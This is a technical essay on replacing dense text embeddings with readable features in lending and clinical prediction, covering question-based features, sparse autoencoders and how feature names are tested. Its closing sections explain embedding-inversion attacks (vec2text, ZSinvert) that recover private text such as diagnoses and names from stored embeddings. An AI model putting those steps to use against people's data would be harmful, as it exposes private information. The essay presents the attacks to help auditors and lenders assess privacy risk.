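Hospitals often need more detail than a yes-or-no answer gives. *ClinStructor*, by K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson (2025), turns the notes written when patients enter intensive care into short written answers to 50 questions. To choose the questions, a large language model reads 1,000 notes, proposes 20 questions for each, and scores how much each question should matter for predicting death. Software merges questions that have the same wording or label, adds up their scores and keeps the top 50, such as "what is the patient's age?" The large language model then answers all 50 from each patient's note, or writes "N/A". Finally, a smaller language model learns to predict death from the questions and answers.

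The best AUC was 0.860 with one family of models and 0.869 with another. Training the same kinds of model on the full notes gave 0.889 and 0.882. The loss is modest, but the comparison is with language models trained on whole notes, not with a decision model on dense embeddings. The main computational burden in use is having a model with 32 or 70 billion parameters read every note. Between 40% and 50% of the answers were "N/A". With one model family, ten questions did almost as well as 50.

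The last stage also brings back some opacity. K and colleagues acknowledge that a clinician can see which 50 answers were used, but not how each one affected the prediction. A logistic model fitted to the answers would show this, but they expect that restricting the answers to numbers and categories could reduce accuracy.

### The accuracy cost

The question and anchor methods share a set of general benchmarks. In the table, "similarity" measures agreement with human ratings of how alike two texts are, "clustering" measures agreement with known topics, and "retrieval" measures how high relevant documents rank in a search. Higher scores are better. AnglE is a strong dense encoder, and the anchor results use it too.

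| Representation | Numbers per text | Similarity | Clustering | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 768 | 54.8 | 28.3 | 11.3 |
| Ada-002 | 1,536 | 82.3 | 43.1 | 58.0 |
| AnglE | 1,024 | 85.9 | 42.1 | 56.2 |
| Benara and colleagues' method, rebuilt for general texts | 10,654 | 65.2 | 29.0 | 17.2 |
| Sun and colleagues | 9,614 | 77.6 | 35.5 | 30.0 |
| Oda and colleagues, broadest level | 213 | 66.9 | 26.3 | 6.4 |
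| Oda and colleagues, most specific level | 13,914 | 79.3 | 38.0 | 31.6 |
| Wang and colleagues | 500 | 82.8 | 38.7 | 46.7 |

Question features come fairly close to good dense encoders on similarity tasks but perform far worse in search. Anchor features lose less performance, probably because they keep more of the original embedding. Opitz and colleagues suspect that question features lag because questions that work for every kind of text are hard to find.

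A lender has an easier task because all its texts are about loans, and a short list of features written for one purpose can do well. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026), 29 readable features predicted 62.6% of held-out comparisons correctly, compared with 63.8% for 3,205 hand-engineered features, and the margins of error overlap almost completely.

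*Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification* (Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi, 2026) reports the closest test in lending, though it used credit records written out as text, not borrowers' own words. A language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, proposed ten yes/no features and assigned their values for each record, and a logistic regression used them to predict default. The language model then revised the features over up to 15 rounds, using the regression's mistakes as feedback. Accuracy rose from 65.3% with the first list to 69.0%, compared with 50.7% when the language model predicted default directly. The experiment used only 500 records and did not compare the features with a dense embedding.

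In the Lending Club study, borrowers' own texts raised AUC by 0.0069. If that is all the text adds, a lender that replaces the embedding with readable features can't lose much more than that, unless the new features harm the model.

### Wrong answers, missing questions and misleading names

A readable feature can be wrong. If the language model misses "back full time" and labels the applicant unemployed, she loses the −0.7 and her risk rises to 69.0%. She may catch the error, because she can read "not currently employed" in the notice and send a payslip to correct it.

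Benara and colleagues tested several language models on 54 sets of yes/no questions. Average accuracy was fairly high, but on "Is the input about math research?" the models did little better than chance, because they also answered yes for chemistry and other fields full of numbers. Butler and colleagues recommend checking the accuracy of the answers separately from that of the final prediction. A lender could have two people answer the questions for a few hundred applications without seeing the model's answers, then calculate an error rate for each question. It should also compare error rates across groups of applicants, since a model may make more errors on text by people writing in a second language. The 96% agreement that Sun and colleagues report can't replace this check, because it measures how often the small networks match a language model, not how often they are correct.

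A question list can also leave out the fact that matters. The applicant has been back at work since March, but the answer to the employment question is the same for her as for someone who has held a job for ten years. A language model that writes the questions without seeing the data is no less likely than a person to leave out such a fact. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* reports that a few questions written this way predicted well, but that adding more soon stopped helping.

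A feature's name can mislead even when it is in plain language. One of the ten features in Butler and colleagues' final list is "recent illegal-trade activity", which looks like a garbled label for late payments. A borrower who found it in a refusal letter would reasonably think the lender was accusing her of a crime.

Other features are accurate but still troubling. Barlier and Skrlj (2026), in *LLMs as Feature Engineers for Text-and-Tabular Prediction*, had a language model invent features for judging the quality of programming questions. The most influential one was the spelling and capitalisation of the question's title. Anyone can understand that feature, but in a loan application it could stand in for schooling, first language or dyslexia. An auditor can spot such a proxy because the feature is readable, but only by checking for it. Butler and colleagues left the search for proxies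 in their credit features to later work.

### Dropping the illness question

Suppose the lender decides that illness must not count and deletes that row from the model. The applicant's total falls to −0.4 and her risk to 40.1%, so she gets the loan.

But lenders normally refit a model after removing a feature, and refitting can undo much of the change. Suppose that among past borrowers who gave the same other three answers as she did, 90% had mentioned illness. The old model gave those borrowers a risk of 52.5% and the remaining 10% a risk of 40.1%. The refitted model can't tell the two groups apart, so it gives everyone roughly the average:

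0.9 × 52.5% + 0.1 × 40.1% = 51.3%

The applicant is over the limit again. If borrowers without a gap rarely mention illness, nearly all the lost weight moves to the employment gap, which rises from 0.9 to about 1.35. The lender would now tell her that it refused her because of the gap. This would be true of the new model, although a third of the gap's weight reflects other borrowers' illnesses.

Healthy applicants can end up worse off too. Someone who took six months off to look after a parent, and gave the same three answers, had a risk of 40.1% under the old model and has a risk of 51.3% under the new one. If only half of the past borrowers had mentioned illness, the average would be 46.3% and the lender would approve both applicants. The amount of harm from the refit depends on the lender's records, so the lender has to compare the weights and decisions before and after the refit.

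The lender could instead keep the old weights and set the illness answer to "no" for everybody. That leaves the gap weight at 0.9, but fitting the old model requires past borrowers' diagnoses, which EU law may not let the lender use this way.

An applicant's illness can also affect the decision through the answers to other questions. A language model that reads "cancer treatment" may infer a gap in employment that the text never states. The lender can test for this by removing the diagnosis from the text, asking those questions again and checking whether any answer changes.

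### What naming a fact does to privacy

An organisation that uses readable features can see that it is recording illness and stop. With a dense embedding, it may not know what it has stored. Leaving a question out is simpler than adding noise to an embedding or erasing a concept from it, though it may still be possible to infer the missing answer from the others.

Readable features are also easier for a thief to use. Anyone who copies a table with a column headed "mentions illness" can list every applicant flagged for illness with a single search. To get that information from a dense embedding, the thief needs a way to invert it or a model trained to infer illness from it.

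General-purpose question sets are a particularly bad choice for this reason. Sun and colleagues' set includes "Is the content related to personal health or well-being?" and a question about neurological conditions. A lender that adopted the whole set would create thousands of columns about its applicants, including medical ones that nobody had decided to collect. The *ClinStructor* fields expose even more, since the answers list medications and past diseases. It is safer to use a short list of questions chosen for the decision. If the lender computes the answers from a dense embedding, it should delete the embedding afterwards, because keeping it would add the embedding's privacy risks to those of the answers.

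Wang and colleagues suggest that a company selling embeddings could give customers a few hundred anchor similarities instead of the raw coordinates, which they say "can help avoid some data privacy or leakage concerns". They did not test this, and the paper contains no attempt to reconstruct texts from the anchor vectors or to infer facts about the writers.

Similarities to known anchors can reveal a hidden embedding, because each one gives a linear equation in the embedding's coordinates. Suppose a two-dimensional embedding is (0.6, 0.8) and the anchors are (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1), all of length 1. The similarities are 0.96 and 0.8. The second similarity is the embedding's second coordinate, and substituting it into 0.8x + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96 gives the first coordinate, x = 0.6.

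Similarities to 500 anchors give too few equations to recover all 1,024 coordinates of an embedding. That offers some protection, but the similarities still fix the embedding's position along up to 500 independent directions, and Takeshita and colleagues found half an embedding nearly as useful as the whole. The anchor vectors' benchmark results also suggest that the protection is limited, because a vector that preserves so much meaning may well preserve a diagnosis.

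Letting customers choose the anchors, which Wang and colleagues also propose, would weaken the protection further. A customer could submit the same text with three different sets of 500 anchors and have enough equations to recover the full embedding, as long as the anchors are varied enough and the company doesn't round the similarities too heavily. The customer could also choose "I am being treated for cancer" as an anchor and look at the score. Keeping the anchors secret would block the direct calculation, but someone with enough labelled examples could still train a model to infer illness from the vectors.

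### Comparing no text, readable features and a dense embedding

Barlier and Skrlj ran the comparison a lender needs, but not on decisions about people. They predicted whether Kickstarter projects would reach their funding goal, whether readers would find Amazon book reviews helpful, and whether Stack Overflow questions were of high quality. A large language model proposed about 90 features per round, a cheaper model assigned their values, and a search kept at most ten. The table shows AUC.

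| Inputs | Kickstarter | Amazon | Stack Overflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary features only | 0.744 | 0.761 | 0.854 |
| Plus ten readable features | 0.764 | 0.837 | 0.932 |
| Plus dense embedding | 0.757 | 0.820 | 0.951 |
| Plus both | 0.768 | 0.848 | 0.961 |

Ten readable features outperformed the dense embedding on two of the three tasks. However, the embedding was a weak baseline because it came from a small encoder and Barlier and Skrlj compressed it to 50 numbers. They also appear to have chosen the ten features using the same data splits that produced the scores, which would inflate the readable features' results.

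A lender can avoid both problems with a procedure like this:

1. Set aside the most recent loans with known outcomes as a test set. Write the questions, choose among them and tune every model on older loans only.
2. Train three models with the same ordinary features and the same type of decision model. Give the first no text, the second the readable features and the third a full embedding from a current encoder. Put equal effort into tuning each.
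3. Train a fourth model on the readable features and the embedding together.
4. Compare the models on the same test borrowers, using AUC and the decisions at the lender's real cut-off. Count wrongly refused repayers and wrongly approved defaulters separately. Butler and colleagues show why: their language model's 50.7% accuracy looked like the result of a hard task, but it had labelled about four in five borrowers as likely to default.
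5. Resample the test borrowers many times to see how much the differences between models vary. With few defaulters, the test may not be able to tell the models apart.
6. Check the readable answers against human answers, refit without each sensitive feature, and look for groups whose refusals increase.

The lender should decide before the test how large a gain would justify using features it can't explain. If the model with no text does as well as the others, the lender should stop collecting the text, which also removes the privacy problem. If the readable features do as well as the embedding, the lender has little reason to keep the embedding.

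Replacing the embedding is harder when the fourth model clearly beats the second, because the embedding then contains something useful that the questions leave out. Barlier and Skrlj look for what's missing in the pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order, and ask a language model for a feature that would separate them. A lender could do the same with its older loans, and check any new question on borrowers it hasn't used yet. It could also use a sparse autoencoder to break the embedding into features that people can try to name.

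## Breaking an existing embedding into named features

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites an embedding as a short list of features drawn from a large learned dictionary. A lender can apply one to embeddings it already uses, without changing the encoder or the decision model. People have to write yes/no questions in advance, but the autoencoder learns its features, so they can include things nobody thought to ask about. Someone still has to work out what each feature means, and the features usually leave some of the embedding unexplained.

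### Encoding and rebuilding an embedding

Each dictionary entry is a direction, which is a list of numbers as long as the embedding. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, use a common version with three steps:

u = W(e − b) + c

z = u, with all but the k largest entries set to 0

ê = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …

Here e is the embedding and b is a learned starting point. The learned numbers in W and c give every dictionary entry a score, u. The vector z holds the activations, at most k of which are non-zero. The embedding rebuilt from the directions d₁, d₂ and so on is ê. Training adjusts all the learned numbers to minimize the squared distance |e − ê|² across many texts. One of Bouchacourt and Brison's autoencoders rewrites 1,024 coordinates using a dictionary of 3,072 entries, with k = 64.

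The limit on active features makes sense because, as noted earlier, any one text involves only a few concepts. Without the limit, the network could rebuild the embedding perfectly without separating any concepts.

For example, an invented dictionary has three directions: (0.71, 0.71) for illness, (−0.71, 0.71) for debt and (0, 1) for work. If b and c are zero and each score is the dot product of the embedding and the direction, the embedding (0.6, 0.8) from the rotation example scores 0.99 for illness, 0.14 for debt and 0.80 for work. If k is 1, only illness stays active, and the rebuilt embedding is (0.7, 0.7). The reconstruction error is the original embedding minus the rebuilt one, (−0.1, 0.1), and its squared length is only 2% of the original's.

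### Dividing the score among features

Writing r for the reconstruction error, the embedding is exactly

e = b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + r

For a linear decision model, taking the dot product of both sides with the weights w divides the text's contribution to the score:

w·e = z₁(w·d₁) + z₂(w·d₂) + … + w·b + w·r

Each feature contributes its activation times the dot product of the weights and the feature's direction. The term w·b is the same for every applicant, and w·r is the part of the score that the features don't explain. Rotating the embedding, the weights and the dictionary together changes none of these terms, so the contributions don't depend on the choice of axes.

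With the weights (2, −1) from the rotation example, illness contributes 0.7 to the score and the reconstruction error contributes −0.3, which gives the same total of 0.4 as before. The error has this effect even though the autoencoder lost only 2% of the embedding's squared length, because training minimizes reconstruction error without regard to which directions the decision model weights heavily. A good average reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that the unexplained part of a score is small, so a lender has to calculate it for each applicant.

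This larger invented case might describe the cancer patient's application, with several active features.

| Part of the embedding | Activation | w · direction | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Gap in employment" | 0.6 | 1.5 | +0.90 |
| "Working full time" | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.30 |
| "Consolidating debt" | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.05 |
| Constant | | | +0.05 |
| Reconstruction error | | | −0.20 |
| Total | | | 0.40 |

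The lender must report the −0.20. Without it, the explanation adds up to 0.60, which implies that the text multiplied the odds of default by about 1.8, when it actually multiplied them by about 1.5. The −0.20 is also a net figure, so it could combine a large contribution that raised her risk with a slightly larger one that lowered it. A diagnosis that few applicants mention might contribute to it, because giving a rare concept its own dictionary entry does little to reduce an autoencoder's training loss.

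The exact division works only for linear models. With decision trees, the lender could estimate Shapley values by treating each feature and the reconstruction error as separate inputs, but would have to choose how to calculate them.

### Naming features and testing the names

A new dictionary entry has a number but no name. Holland and colleagues named the features in Glyph automatically. For each feature of the radiology reports, they gave a language model 20 reports in which the feature was strongly active and 20 in which it was inactive or nearly inactive, and asked for one sentence describing what was specific to the first group. They then mixed 20 reports in which the feature was active with 20 in which it was inactive, all from other patients, and had the language model sort them using only that sentence.

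A name passed if the language model sorted at least 75% of the reports correctly, where guessing would average 50%. At the original hospital, 88.6% of the names for report features passed, and 76.6% and 86.7% passed at two outside sites. This is encouraging for names that no person wrote. However, Holland and colleagues named only features that predicted later disease, and a name can pass even if the model sorts one report in four incorrectly.

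Bouchacourt and Brison set a harder task, in which a language model had to estimate from a feature's name alone how likely the feature was to be active on a new text. For one of their autoencoders, the estimates correlated with actual activity at 0.44 on the collection used for training, and at 0.23 to 0.33 on five other medical collections. Five medical experts did much better on a small sample, where their averaged judgements were right for 27 of 30 passages. But the features in that sample came from the 60 with the best automatic scores, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary features.

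A poor score can mean that the feature has no clear meaning, or only that the language model described it badly. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, avoid this ambiguity by testing features without descriptions. They show a person four snippets of text that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and ask for the odd one out. On 56 features from a small language model, the researchers themselves chose correctly 65% of the time, against 20% for guessing. A third of the features scored above 80%, and about one in seven below 30%. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.84, so a language model can do much of this checking.

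People found the odd one out less often when the activations were weak. In an individual explanation, a feature name based on the strongest examples, such as "Consolidating debt" in the table above, may therefore not fit a person whose text barely activates the feature.

Some features predict well but are hard to name. One of Glyph's features, drawn from CT scans, was associated with 96 of the 141 diseases studied. Holland and colleagues looked at the scans and tested several explanations, but they still call it an "uncharacterized hepatobiliary pattern".

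### Using only the features

A lender could train a new decision model on the activations instead of the embedding. The score would then not depend on the reconstruction error, but the model could lose any useful information in that error.

In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) used named features to detect AI-written text. They took the features from a language model's internal numbers for each token, not from stored embeddings. They kept each feature's highest activation in each document, discarded features whose names scored below 0.7 in an automatic test, and trained a logistic model on the rest. The table shows AUC, and its last two columns are for texts from sources outside the training data.

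| Detector | Texts like the training data | COLING test set | RAID test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned neural detector | 0.998 | 0.856 | 0.936 |
| Named features of that detector | 0.992 | 0.824 | 0.920 |
| Named features of the original language model | 0.969 | 0.953 | 0.945 |
| Grammar and style measures | 0.819 | 0.777 | 0.775 |

Switching to named features only slightly reduced the fine-tuned detector's performance. Features from the language model before it was fine-tuned to detect AI text did better on unfamiliar sources than the neural detector. The dictionary may not be the reason for this, because the main comparison doesn't include a simple classifier trained on the same language model's raw numbers.

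In medical search, Bouchacourt and Brison added a training goal that moved the embeddings of questions closer to those of the documents that answer them. For one encoder, this raised the ranking score on the training collection's test questions from 53.1 to 60.5 with 256 active features. A version without sparsity reached 61.9, so the gain came from the extra goal. The sparse version beat the original embeddings on two of the five other collections and lost on three. Holland and colleagues report that sparse features kept most of the predictive information in their embeddings, though less of it for radiology reports than for scans. The features also reconstructed report embeddings less accurately at outside hospitals. A lender that enters a new market can likewise expect its features to leave more of each embedding unexplained.

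Sparse features can also explain why a search returned a particular text. Once each text's list of activations is scaled to length 1, the similarity of two texts is the sum of the products of their matching activations. For the question "What is the impact of kidney stones on quality of life?", the top result's similarity includes 0.30 from a feature named "quality of life" and 0.24 from "kidney stones". Another question asked about laboratory monitoring of newborns on retinoid drugs. A passage about acne patients ranked fourth, while the passage with the answer ranked 23rd because it contained neither "laboratory" nor "monitoring" and didn't activate those features. The "infant health" feature favoured the correct passage, but three other features outweighed it. A lender could use this breakdown instead of the tables of word pairs described earlier, but it only explains searches that run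 on the sparse features, so a lender that searches with the original embeddings would have to switch.

### Do sparse autoencoders beat simpler methods?

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested whether sparse autoencoder features help to detect 113 specific things from a language model's internal activations, such as whether a headline ran on the front page. The test assumed a developer who already had five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and XGBoost, and picked whichever did best on validation data. Adding the features as another option slightly lowered average test performance, and the developer would have picked them for only 14 of the 113 tasks. The features also gave no advantage when data was scarce, classes were unbalanced or examples were mislabelled, and they often did worse than logistic regression when the test texts differed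 from the training texts.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept these results. They reason that the rebuilt embedding has less information than the original, so someone who already knows what to look for should use the original. They argue that sparse autoencoders are powerful for finding concepts nobody has specified, such as an unknown influence that biases a model's decisions. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) give similar advice in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a review of 138 studies. For a known target, they would start with a well-tuned classifier trained directly on that target. They find a sparse autoencoder more compelling when a reusable list of detailed features helps to discover something or to answer many questions.

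This reply narrows the method's purpose, and every discovery still needs a test. If a dense embedding predicts default better than a lender's yes/no questions do, the lender can look for dictionary features that account for the difference. Suppose one of them seems to mean "recently returned to work". The lender can turn that into a yes/no question and test it like any other new question. If it improves predictions, the lender can use it without the dictionary.

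### Split features and changing dictionaries

One concept can be spread over several features, a problem known as feature splitting. Holland and colleagues show a breakdown for a patient with a 74.9% predicted risk of chronic kidney disease. A laboratory feature named "low serum albumin" has a share of +3.14%. Another, whose name begins with "hypoalbuminemia" (the medical term for low serum albumin), has a share of −7.02%. A patient who read both would see low albumin listed as both raising and lowering her risk. Adding the shares of related features would remove the contradiction, but someone has to decide which features belong together.

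In a related problem, called absorption, a broad feature is inactive on some texts it should cover because a more specific feature is active instead. A dictionary's "illness" feature might be inactive on the cancer patient's text because a separate "cancer" feature covers it. An auditor who counted refusals among applicants with "illness" active would miss her. Lamsiyah and colleagues warn against treating an inactive feature as proof that the information is absent.

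Holland and colleagues tried to limit splitting by training nested dictionaries. The first 128 entries have to rebuild the embedding as well as possible on their own, then the first 512, and so on up to 8,192, which pushes broad concepts into the early entries. The two albumin features came from a nested dictionary, so nesting did not eliminate splitting.

The choice of k, the number of active features the autoencoder keeps, can matter too. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite an experiment on artificial data built from 128 known features. An autoencoder that kept 20 active features recovered 98.4% of the known features, and one that kept 50 recovered 23.4%. This check isn't possible with real loan applications, because nobody has a list of their true features.

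The explanation no longer depends on how the embedding is rotated, but it does depend on the dictionary, and a second training run can produce a different dictionary even with the same settings. Paulo and Belrose titled a paper on this "Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features" (cited in *ClasSAE*, 2026). Suppose the lender retrains its dictionary and gets this division for the same applicant (again invented): +0.60 for "recovering from illness", −0.25 for "back at work", +0.05 for the constant and 0.00 for the reconstruction error. The total is still 0.40, and the decision model hasn't changed. But the main reason is now her health instead of a gap in employment, and a lender could be tempted to keep the dictionary that gives the more convenient answer.

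The lender should therefore train several dictionaries and report whether they agree. Agreement still wouldn't prove that the names are right, since the same badly named feature could appear in every dictionary.

### Names that are too broad or simply wrong

The kidney stone question above also activated a feature named "pandemic impact", although the question is not about a pandemic. The feature might respond to questions about the impact of anything, in which case the name is too narrow.

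Names that are too broad are harder to catch. Dugan and colleagues give the example of a feature that responds to "Tom" only after "Hello". If "Tom" appears only after "Hello" in the data, a language model will probably name the feature "Tom", and the name will pass every test on that data. In an informal check, they found that about half the names they examined fitted almost perfectly and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

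The same thing could happen in lending. Suppose a feature labeled "gap in employment" responds to time off work only when the reason is medical. If nearly all the gaps in the lender's test applications are medical, the label would pass the test, and the lender would give applicants a lawful-sounding reason for a score that depends on their health. To find the error, the lender would have to include test applications from people who stopped work to look after a child, study or travel.

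### An active feature may not affect the decision

A feature named "cancer treatment" can have an activation of 0.8 and still contribute nothing to a linear model's output, if the model's weight vector is at right angles to the feature's direction. A list of active features therefore describes the text, but explaining the decision also requires each feature's contribution.

To measure a feature's effect, the lender can subtract it from the embedding and run the decision model again. Lamsiyah and colleagues stress that the edit should keep the reconstruction error. In the case above, subtracting "Gap in employment" lowers the score from 0.40 to −0.50, a drop of 0.90. If the lender instead rebuilt the embedding from only the remaining features, it would also drop the reconstruction error. The score would then be −0.30, and the feature's effect would appear to be 0.70.

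Even the correct edit may produce an embedding that doesn't correspond to any text, so measuring a feature's effect on the score is different from measuring the effect of the fact it is named after. To compare the two, Dugan and colleagues gave a language model a feature's name and had it rewrite documents to remove only what the name described. They then compared the change in the detector's output with the feature's calculated importance.

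On academic peer reviews, the correlation was between 0.69 and 0.81, and the output moved in the expected direction for 89% to 99% of features. On the general COLING texts, the correlation was between 0.36 and 0.62, and the output moved in the expected direction for only 60% to 81% of features. Some of the mismatch may come from the rewriting, which also changed features it was supposed to leave alone. But on these figures, a lender that relied on names alone could get the direction of an effect wrong for a substantial minority of features.

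### Uses in a developer's audit

A developer can work with imperfect feature names, because a wrong name wastes some time but the developer can check it before changing anything. The main difficulty is deciding which of several thousand features to look at.

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents a tool for this called SAEfarer, developed at Northeastern University and the American bank Capital One. For each feature, SAEfarer collects the texts that activate the feature and counts the model's classifications and the correct ones. The developer can then rank features by a particular kind of error. The demonstration used a model that sorts news articles into four topics, so a developer could look for features common in technology stories that the model had mistaken for business stories.

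A lender could rank features by how often its model refuses applicants who would have repaid. If the model refused 8% of all such applicants but 21% of those whose texts activate "recovering from illness" (invented figures), the developer would have a reason to investigate. The feature may not be the cause, since those applicants might also have lower incomes.

Five doctoral students who tried SAEfarer generally liked it, but some doubted the quality of the features. They also wanted to see whole articles instead of snippets, partly because they couldn't tell whether the model was wrong or the article had the wrong label. The evaluation involved no bank staff or credit decisions.

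Features can also expose shortcuts. One of Dugan and colleagues' detectors for peer reviews relied on double colons after bold headings, which appeared in 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o and 11 by people. The equivalent in lending might be a phrase that a broker's website inserts into every application. A word-level method could find such a phrase too, but with a ranked dictionary, a developer doesn't have to read thousands of individual explanations first.

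### From a feature name to a notice

Suppose the lender refuses the cancer patient and wants to tell her that a gap in employment counted against her, because the feature with that name contributed +0.90. The reason has to describe accurately what the model used, so the lender would need to check several things:

1. People who see only the name can tell which new loan applications activate the feature. The test includes near misses, such as illness without a gap, and activations as weak as hers.
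2. Her application actually mentions the gap.
3. Dictionaries from several training runs give the same main reason for her score.
4. The unexplained part is below a limit that the lender set in advance. Above it, the lender uses another method.
5. Natural rewrites without the gap, as described earlier, confirm what the notice says.

None of these studies tested feature names in notices to the people a decision affects. The first four checks can't replace the fifth, because a feature can be stable and well named but still respond differently from the fact it is named after. If the rewrites consistently lead to approval, they support the notice even if the lender never trained a dictionary.

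The lender can try removing every fact in turn from a sixteen-word application. A ten-page medical record contains too many facts for that, so a hospital could use the named features that contribute most to decide which facts to test first.

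## Testing what a stored embedding reveals

A lender that deletes an applicant's text and keeps only the embedding may believe it no longer stores the diagnosis the text mentioned. Xu and Dray count embeddings of discharge summaries as a layer of privacy and call them "non-invertible, lossy representations of the input". They argue that an encoder can give many texts the same list of numbers, and that it drops detail about individual words and their order. They think someone could recover a paraphrase at best.

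An embedding can easily hold a short, plausible sentence. The invented application has nineteen tokens. If they come from a vocabulary of 50,000, they hold at most 297 bits of information, while the plus and minus signs of 768 coordinates could alone hold 768 bits. Many texts must in principle share an embedding, because there are more possible texts than possible embeddings, but nearly all of those texts are gibberish. A discharge summary of several thousand tokens is a much tighter fit, so the assumption is more reasonable for Xu and Dray's documents than for a loan application. This calculation shows only how much an embedding could hold, so researchers test what it does hold by trying to recover the text.

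### Guessing, embedding and correcting

Reconstructing a text from its embedding is called embedding inversion. The best-known method is vec2text, which Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, built from two small language models. It works in a loop:

1. The first model, the inverter, reads the target embedding and writes a guess at the text.
2. The attacker runs the guess through the encoder that produced the target.
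3. The second model, the corrector, receives the target embedding, the guess's embedding, the difference between them and the words of the guess. It writes a new guess.
4. The attacker repeats the last two steps, and can keep several candidates at once and continue with those whose embeddings are closest to the target.

Suppose the target is the cancer patient's toy embedding from earlier, (0.6, 0.7, −0.2). In this invented run, the first guess is "Paying off a card after time away from work". Its embedding, (0.7, 0.5, 0.1), has a cosine similarity of 0.92 to the target. Subtracting it from the target gives (−0.1, 0.2, −0.3). The corrector has learned from millions of examples which changes in wording move an embedding in that direction, and it produces "Consolidating card debt after cancer treatment; working again since March". The new embedding, (0.6, 0.7, −0.1), raises the similarity to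 0.99. The attacker never sees the original text, but can tell from the similarity that the guesses are improving.

The attacker needs the target embedding, the ability to run texts through the encoder, and a large set of texts with their embeddings for training the two models, but not the encoder's weights. Anyone who can use the encoder can easily make the training set by embedding public web pages. Morris and colleagues used five million passages, which they estimated would cost $35 to embed at 2023 prices, and trained their slowest model in about two days on four graphics processors.

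In a 2023 study, vec2text exactly recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages from embeddings made with GTR-base, an encoder anyone can download. Its first guess was never exactly right, so every exact recovery depended on later corrections. With OpenAI's Ada-002 encoder, exact recovery fell from 61% for passages of about 32 tokens to 8% for passages of about 81 tokens. But reconstructions of the longer passages still had a word-overlap score of 84 out of 100, so most of the words were recovered even when the match wasn't exact.

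Morris and colleagues also tested Vec2text on hospital notes from a public, de-identified database. They used a version with fake names in place of the real ones that had been removed, and cut each note to 32 tokens. Vec2text recovered only 26% of the notes exactly, but it recovered 89% of the full names. It did best on general words such as "arrived" and "transferred", and worst on specific medical terms such as "hypoxic". A hospital that measured only exact recovery would underestimate the risk, because many notes that were not recovered exactly still revealed names.

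### What later tests found

In *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings*, Seputis and Langerak (2025) repeated the main experiment with the original trained models and recovered 94% of the passages. Several other results were weaker than in 2023. For example, the word-overlap score on a set of biomedical texts was 43 instead of 60. The original study used other versions of the models and smaller samples, which may partly explain this difference.

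They also found that vec2text is sensitive to text length. The 61% figure for Ada-002 came from an unreleased model trained on 32-token texts. When Seputis and Langerak used the released model, trained on texts of up to 128 tokens, they recovered only 5% of the 32-token passages, although the embeddings were just as revealing. An auditor's poor results with a ready-made inverter may therefore be due to the inverter rather than the embeddings.

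Their test on leaked passwords bears directly on the claim that embeddings drop word-level detail. The same Ada-002 model, which nobody had trained on passwords, recovered 36% of the easy ones, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones. A password has little meaning to preserve, so the embedding must have kept something about its characters. An account number or an unusual surname in a loan application might survive in the same way. (The GTR-base model recovered no passwords at all.)

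In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) report more recent rates. They trained vec2text for two commercial encoders, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and Mistral's mistral-embed, and again for GTR-base. They tested it on 800 texts of 60 to 80 characters in each of five categories. The table shows the percentage of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

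| Type of text | text-embedding-3-small | mistral-embed | GTR-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions | 47.4 | 31.6 | 14.8 |
| General instructions | 24.5 | 18.5 | 11.1 |
| The same instructions, reworded | 19.8 | 12.6 | 8.1 |
| Wikipedia passages | 14.4 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| Short pieces of code | 9.8 | 7.0 | 6.0 |

The health-related texts were requests that people might type into a chatbot, not clinical notes or patient records. They were selected because they contained words such as "disease" or "doctor". Elaasar and Lopes suggest that stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of…" may have made them easier to recover. The invented application is 99 characters long and contains no such phrase, so the lower rates may be a better guide to it.

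However, these rates are far below what an attack could recover. An attack in 2023 recovered 92% of Wikipedia passages from GTR-base embeddings, compared with 9% of the texts here. Different texts and training explain some of that gap, but the attack here was also much less thorough. It made at most five corrections, compared with fifty by Morris and colleagues, and followed only one candidate at a time. Elaasar and Lopes also trained on passages of up to 128 tokens, far longer than the texts they tested, and Seputis and Langerak's results suggest that this weakens the attack. Each figure comes from a single training run, so small differences between encoders mean little.

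Elaasar and Lopes report a similarity score above 87 out of 100 for every kind of prose, but they did not measure how often the reconstructions recovered names, numbers or illnesses. A reconstruction that changed "six months" to "three months" or one disease to another could score almost as well as a perfect one.

### Methods that need less

Training an inverter for text-embedding-3-small took Elaasar and Lopes about 60 hours on five graphics processors. Newer methods avoid most of that effort. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) presents ZSinvert, which needs no training for the particular encoder. An ordinary language model proposes ways to continue a text word by word, the encoder embeds each partial text, and the search keeps the 30 whose embeddings are closest to the target. The search then restarts from the best result and looks for similar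 sentences whose embeddings are closer still. Reconstructing one passage took 90 seconds on a single graphics processor.

The reconstructed wording is less accurate than vec2text's at its best, scoring 50 to 60 out of 100 for word overlap on 32-token passages. Zhang and colleagues argue that a thief usually wants the confidential content, not the exact words. They reconstructed the openings of emails from Enron, the collapsed American energy company, and a language model judged that more than 80% of the reconstructions leaked information. But the bar was very low, because a reconstruction only had to leak "any information about the original email". A reconstruction of the cancer patient's application that mentioned only debt would have counted as a leak.

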